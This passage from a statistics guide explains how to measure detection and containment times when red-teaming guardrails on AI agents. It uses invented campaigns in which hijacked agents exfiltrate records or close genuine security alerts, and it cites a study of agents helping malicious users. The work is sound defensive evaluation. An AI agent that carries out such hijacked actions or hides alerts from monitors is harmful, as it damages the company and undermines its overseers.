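(7 − 9.7)² ÷ 9.7 + (9 − 6.3)² ÷ 6.3 ≈ 1.9

The test statistic falls short of the 3.84 needed for significance at the 0.05 level (p is about 0.17). The restricted mean fell from 24 minutes to 11.1, but ten attacks per configuration are too few to rule out chance.

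According to *Empirical methods for the validation of time-to-event mathematical models*, the test assumes that censoring is unrelated to the outcome and that the recorded times are accurate. It is most sensitive when the ratio between the two configurations' detection rates is constant over time. It remains valid when the ratio varies, but can miss a real difference. For example, a new monitor might catch obvious attacks within seconds but take longer than the old one to catch subtle ones. The two curves would then cross, and the early gains and late losses would partly cancel in the totals.

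A team that cares most about the first few minutes can use a variant called the Gehan test. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data*, a guide for joint-replacement researchers, explains that this test weights each event by the number of cases still at risk, so early events count for more. As with severity weights, the team should choose the test before it sees the data.

### Differences in restricted mean time

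The company also needs to know how much time it gained. Medical trials usually report a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which an event happens in two groups. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, argue against relying on it because, if the ratio changes over time, a single figure depends on how long the study ran. They give the example of surgery that raises the risk of death at first and lowers it later.

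They prefer the difference in restricted means, which is the area between the two curves. In the example this difference is 12.9 minutes, so the second configuration reduced undetected time within the first hour by that much per attack, on average. This measure doesn't require the ratio to be constant, and in their experience a test based on it is about as sensitive as the log-rank test when the ratio is roughly constant.

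The result depends on the time limit. If the team had stopped at 15 minutes, the restricted means would have been 9.9 and 6.6 minutes, a difference of only 3.3 minutes. The team should therefore set the limit in advance, on practical grounds such as how long a stolen session stays valid.

The same calculation works when "time" means the number of attempts. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) tested whether tool-using agents would help a malicious user, trying up to ten attack plans per task, each with up to ten conversational turns. They plotted the share of tasks in which an attack had succeeded by the end of each plan and added up the ten shares. Suppose attacks succeed on 60% of tasks against each of two agents, always at the first plan for one and always at the tenth for the other. The overall success rates are equal, but the scores are 6.0 and 0.6, reflecting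 the far greater effort an attacker would need against the second agent.

### Pairing times by scenario

The ordinary log-rank test does not use the fact that each scenario ran under both configurations. Peto and colleagues describe a stratified version, which calculates the expected counts separately within groups of similar patients and then adds them. A red team can treat each scenario as its own group.

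With one run per configuration, however, each scenario shows only which run the SOC detected first. Under the null hypothesis, both attacks are equally likely to be detected first. After that, only one attack remains, and its expected and observed counts are always equal, so the second detection doesn't affect the result. The test therefore resembles McNemar's and can't distinguish a guardrail that saved one minute from one that saved fifty.

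For each scenario, the team subtracts the time with the guardrail from the time without it, counting a missed attack as 60 minutes, and then averages the differences. This comparison only includes attacks that succeeded under both configurations, since other attacks don't have two delays to subtract.

### How a useful guardrail can raise the average delay

Suppose that in the invented campaign, the 28 exploits that the guardrail stopped were noisy, such as isolating the payroll server, and the SOC detected them in 4 minutes when there was no guardrail. The 14 that succeeded both with and without the guardrail were quiet, such as closing a genuine alert, and took 40 minutes to detect in each configuration. The four that succeeded only with the guardrail took 4 minutes to detect.

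| | Without the guardrail | With the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Successful exploits | 42 | 18 |
| Mean detection delay | 16 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Median detection delay | 4 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Total undetected time | 672 minutes | 576 minutes |
| Undetected time per attempted attack | 5.6 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| Attempts with harm still undetected after 15 minutes | 14 of 120 | 14 of 120 |

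The mean delay doubled and the median rose tenfold, although the SOC detects each kind of exploit as fast as before. The guardrail removed most of the easy-to-detect exploits, so hard-to-detect ones make up a larger share of the rest. Conversely, a guardrail that let through 28 more noisy exploits would cut the mean delay from 16 minutes to about 11.

The 42 exploits that succeeded before the guardrails and the 18 that succeeded after are different groups of attacks, so their average detection delays don't show the guardrails' effect. An average over all 120 attempts is a better comparison because the attempts are the same in both configurations. If failed attacks count as zero minutes, since they did no harm to detect, the average undetected time falls from 5.6 to 4.8 minutes per attempt.

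That is a drop of 14%, while the exploit success rate fell by 57%. The guardrail mostly stopped attacks that the SOC was already catching quickly. This is clearest with a fixed deadline, since the number of attempts with harm still undetected after 15 minutes didn't change. The team should divide by all attempts here as well, because the share of successful exploits detected within 15 minutes fell from 67% to 22%, which makes the guardrail look harmful.

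In the 14 scenarios where the attack succeeded both before and after the guardrail was added, the guardrail didn't change how fast the SOC detected the attack. This may not hold for other attacks, because the comparison includes only those the guardrail failed to stop. Repeating the campaign might also produce a somewhat different set of scenarios.

Published response times can have the same problem. Xiao and colleagues excluded tasks in which the agent refused or failed to carry out the risky action, since there was no incident to respond to. That is sensible for judging one agent's responses, but a safer model would produce fewer incidents, perhaps of a different kind, so its response times wouldn't be directly comparable.

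### Slow cases and uncertain averages

Detection and containment times are usually skewed, with many short times and a few very long ones. Nine of the ten containment drills described earlier took between 5 and 14 minutes, and the other took 95. The mean is 16.9 minutes, which is longer than any of those nine. It overstates the usual time and doesn't show that an attacker once had an hour and a half.

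The median and high percentiles avoid both problems. The 90th percentile, for example, is the time within which the SOC contains 90% of attacks. Xiao and colleagues give only one figure per stage for each type of agent, so a reader can't tell whether a few responses took minutes instead of seconds. If the team can't calculate a percentile because too many attacks remain undetected, it should give a lower bound. In the first example of ten attacks, the 90th percentile is "more than 60 minutes".

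Estimating high percentiles takes many runs. For a 95% chance that the slowest observed time is at least as long as the true 90th percentile, a team needs 29 independent runs, or 59 for the 95th percentile.

Dehghantanha recommends calculating confidence intervals with the bootstrap, the resampling method described earlier. For the ten drills, the method gives a 95% interval of about 7 to 35 minutes for the mean and 6 to 11 minutes for the median. The mean's interval is wide because about a third of the resamples leave out the 95-minute drill and others include it two or three times. Resampling can't produce a time longer than the slowest drill's, so estimating a high percentile still requires more drills.

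A permutation test gives a p-value without assuming that times follow a particular distribution. If the guardrail made no difference, the labels "with" and "without" would be interchangeable within each scenario. The computer randomly swaps the labels in about half the scenarios, recalculates the difference in undetected time, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of repeats with a difference at least as large as the observed one.

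In the invented campaign, the undetected time changed in only 32 scenarios, falling by 4 minutes in 28 and rising by 4 minutes in the other 4. Because every change was the same size, the permutation test gives the same p-value as McNemar's test, 0.00002, even though the average saving was less than a minute per attempt.

Those times are unrealistically regular. If the delay for each quiet exploit differed by 20 minutes between its two runs, with seven longer and seven shorter, the total saving would still be 96 minutes, but p would rise to about 0.24. Time comparisons may therefore need more scenarios or repeated runs, even when the fall in exploit success is clear.

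### Attacks that finish before anyone notices

Some attacks end because the attacker has everything they wanted. Suppose a hijacked agent copies customer records to an attacker in ten tests. The SOC detects four thefts while they are under way, at 3, 6, 12 and 20 minutes. The other six finish undetected, at 2, 5, 5, 10, 15 and 15 minutes.

The SOC caught three of the ten thefts in progress within 12 minutes and four within 20. Treating the six completed thefts as censored would overstate these results, because the Kaplan–Meier method would then assume that a completed theft could still be caught in progress later, which is impossible. The resulting curve would show the SOC catching 44% of thefts within 12 minutes and 100% within 20.

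Statisticians call completion a *competing event* because it prevents the event of interest. In medicine, a patient who dies of a heart attack can't later die of breast cancer. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that the mistaken calculation describes an ideal world without competing events.

Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, give a correct method in two steps:

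1. Calculate the share of attacks that are still under way and undetected just before each detection. Before minute 6 this is 60%, because one theft has been detected and three have finished.
2. Multiply that share by the proportion of those attacks detected at that moment. At minute 6 this is one in six, which adds 10 percentage points to the share detected in time.

Each of the four detections adds 10 percentage points, for a total of 40%. With complete data, a simple count gives the same result, but this method also handles runs that crash.

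The choice of test depends on the question. *Statistical methods to derive efficacy estimates of anti-malarials* describes a similar choice in drug trials, between the log-rank test and Gray's test. For a SOC, the log-rank test would compare how quickly two monitors detect attacks that are still under way. Gray's test would compare how many attacks each monitor detects before they finish, which is usually what the company wants to know. A guardrail that slows every tool call could increase that number without making the monitor any faster, because each attack would take longer.

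Detecting an attack late still has some value, because the company can warn its customers or reverse a payment. The team should therefore count attacks detected in time, detected late and never detected as three separate outcomes.

### A reporting table for two configurations

One table can hold the main results for both configurations. The example below uses the invented campaign and also assumes that the SOC contains each exploit 6 minutes after detecting it, and that each exploit costs the company £10 per minute until containment. It also assumes that the guardrail wrongly stopped 7 of the 200 legitimate tasks, according to its log.

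| Measure | Without the guardrail | With the guardrail | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful exploits | 42 of 120 (35%) | 18 of 120 (15%) | −20 points (−28.5 to −11.5) |
| Harm undetected after 15 minutes | 14 of 120 (12%) | 14 of 120 (12%) | 0 points (−2.3 to 2.3) |
| Harm uncontained after 30 minutes | 14 of 120 (12%) | 14 of 120 (12%) | 0 points (−2.3 to 2.3) |
| Average damage per attempt | £77 | £57 | −£20 (−£29 to −£11) |
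| Legitimate tasks completed | 184 of 200 (92%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | −2 points (−5.9 to 1.9) |
| Legitimate tasks wrongly stopped | Not applicable | 7 of 200 (3.5%; interval 1.7% to 7.0%) | Not applicable |
| Attack budget per scenario | One fixed text, one run | One fixed text, one run | None |

No scenario changed in the two deadline rows, so the simple formula would give them intervals of zero width. Their intervals therefore use the small-sample correction described earlier.

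The deadline rows count only attempts that did harm and divide by all attempts, so stopping the easy cases can't make the guardrail look worse. A team can add rows for other deadlines, and should report damage separately for each goal if it can't sensibly put a price on the damage for some goals. Dehghantanha's reporting template also lists configuration details and any rate limits. The round in which attackers adapt to the guardrail needs a separate copy of the table, with its own attack budget.
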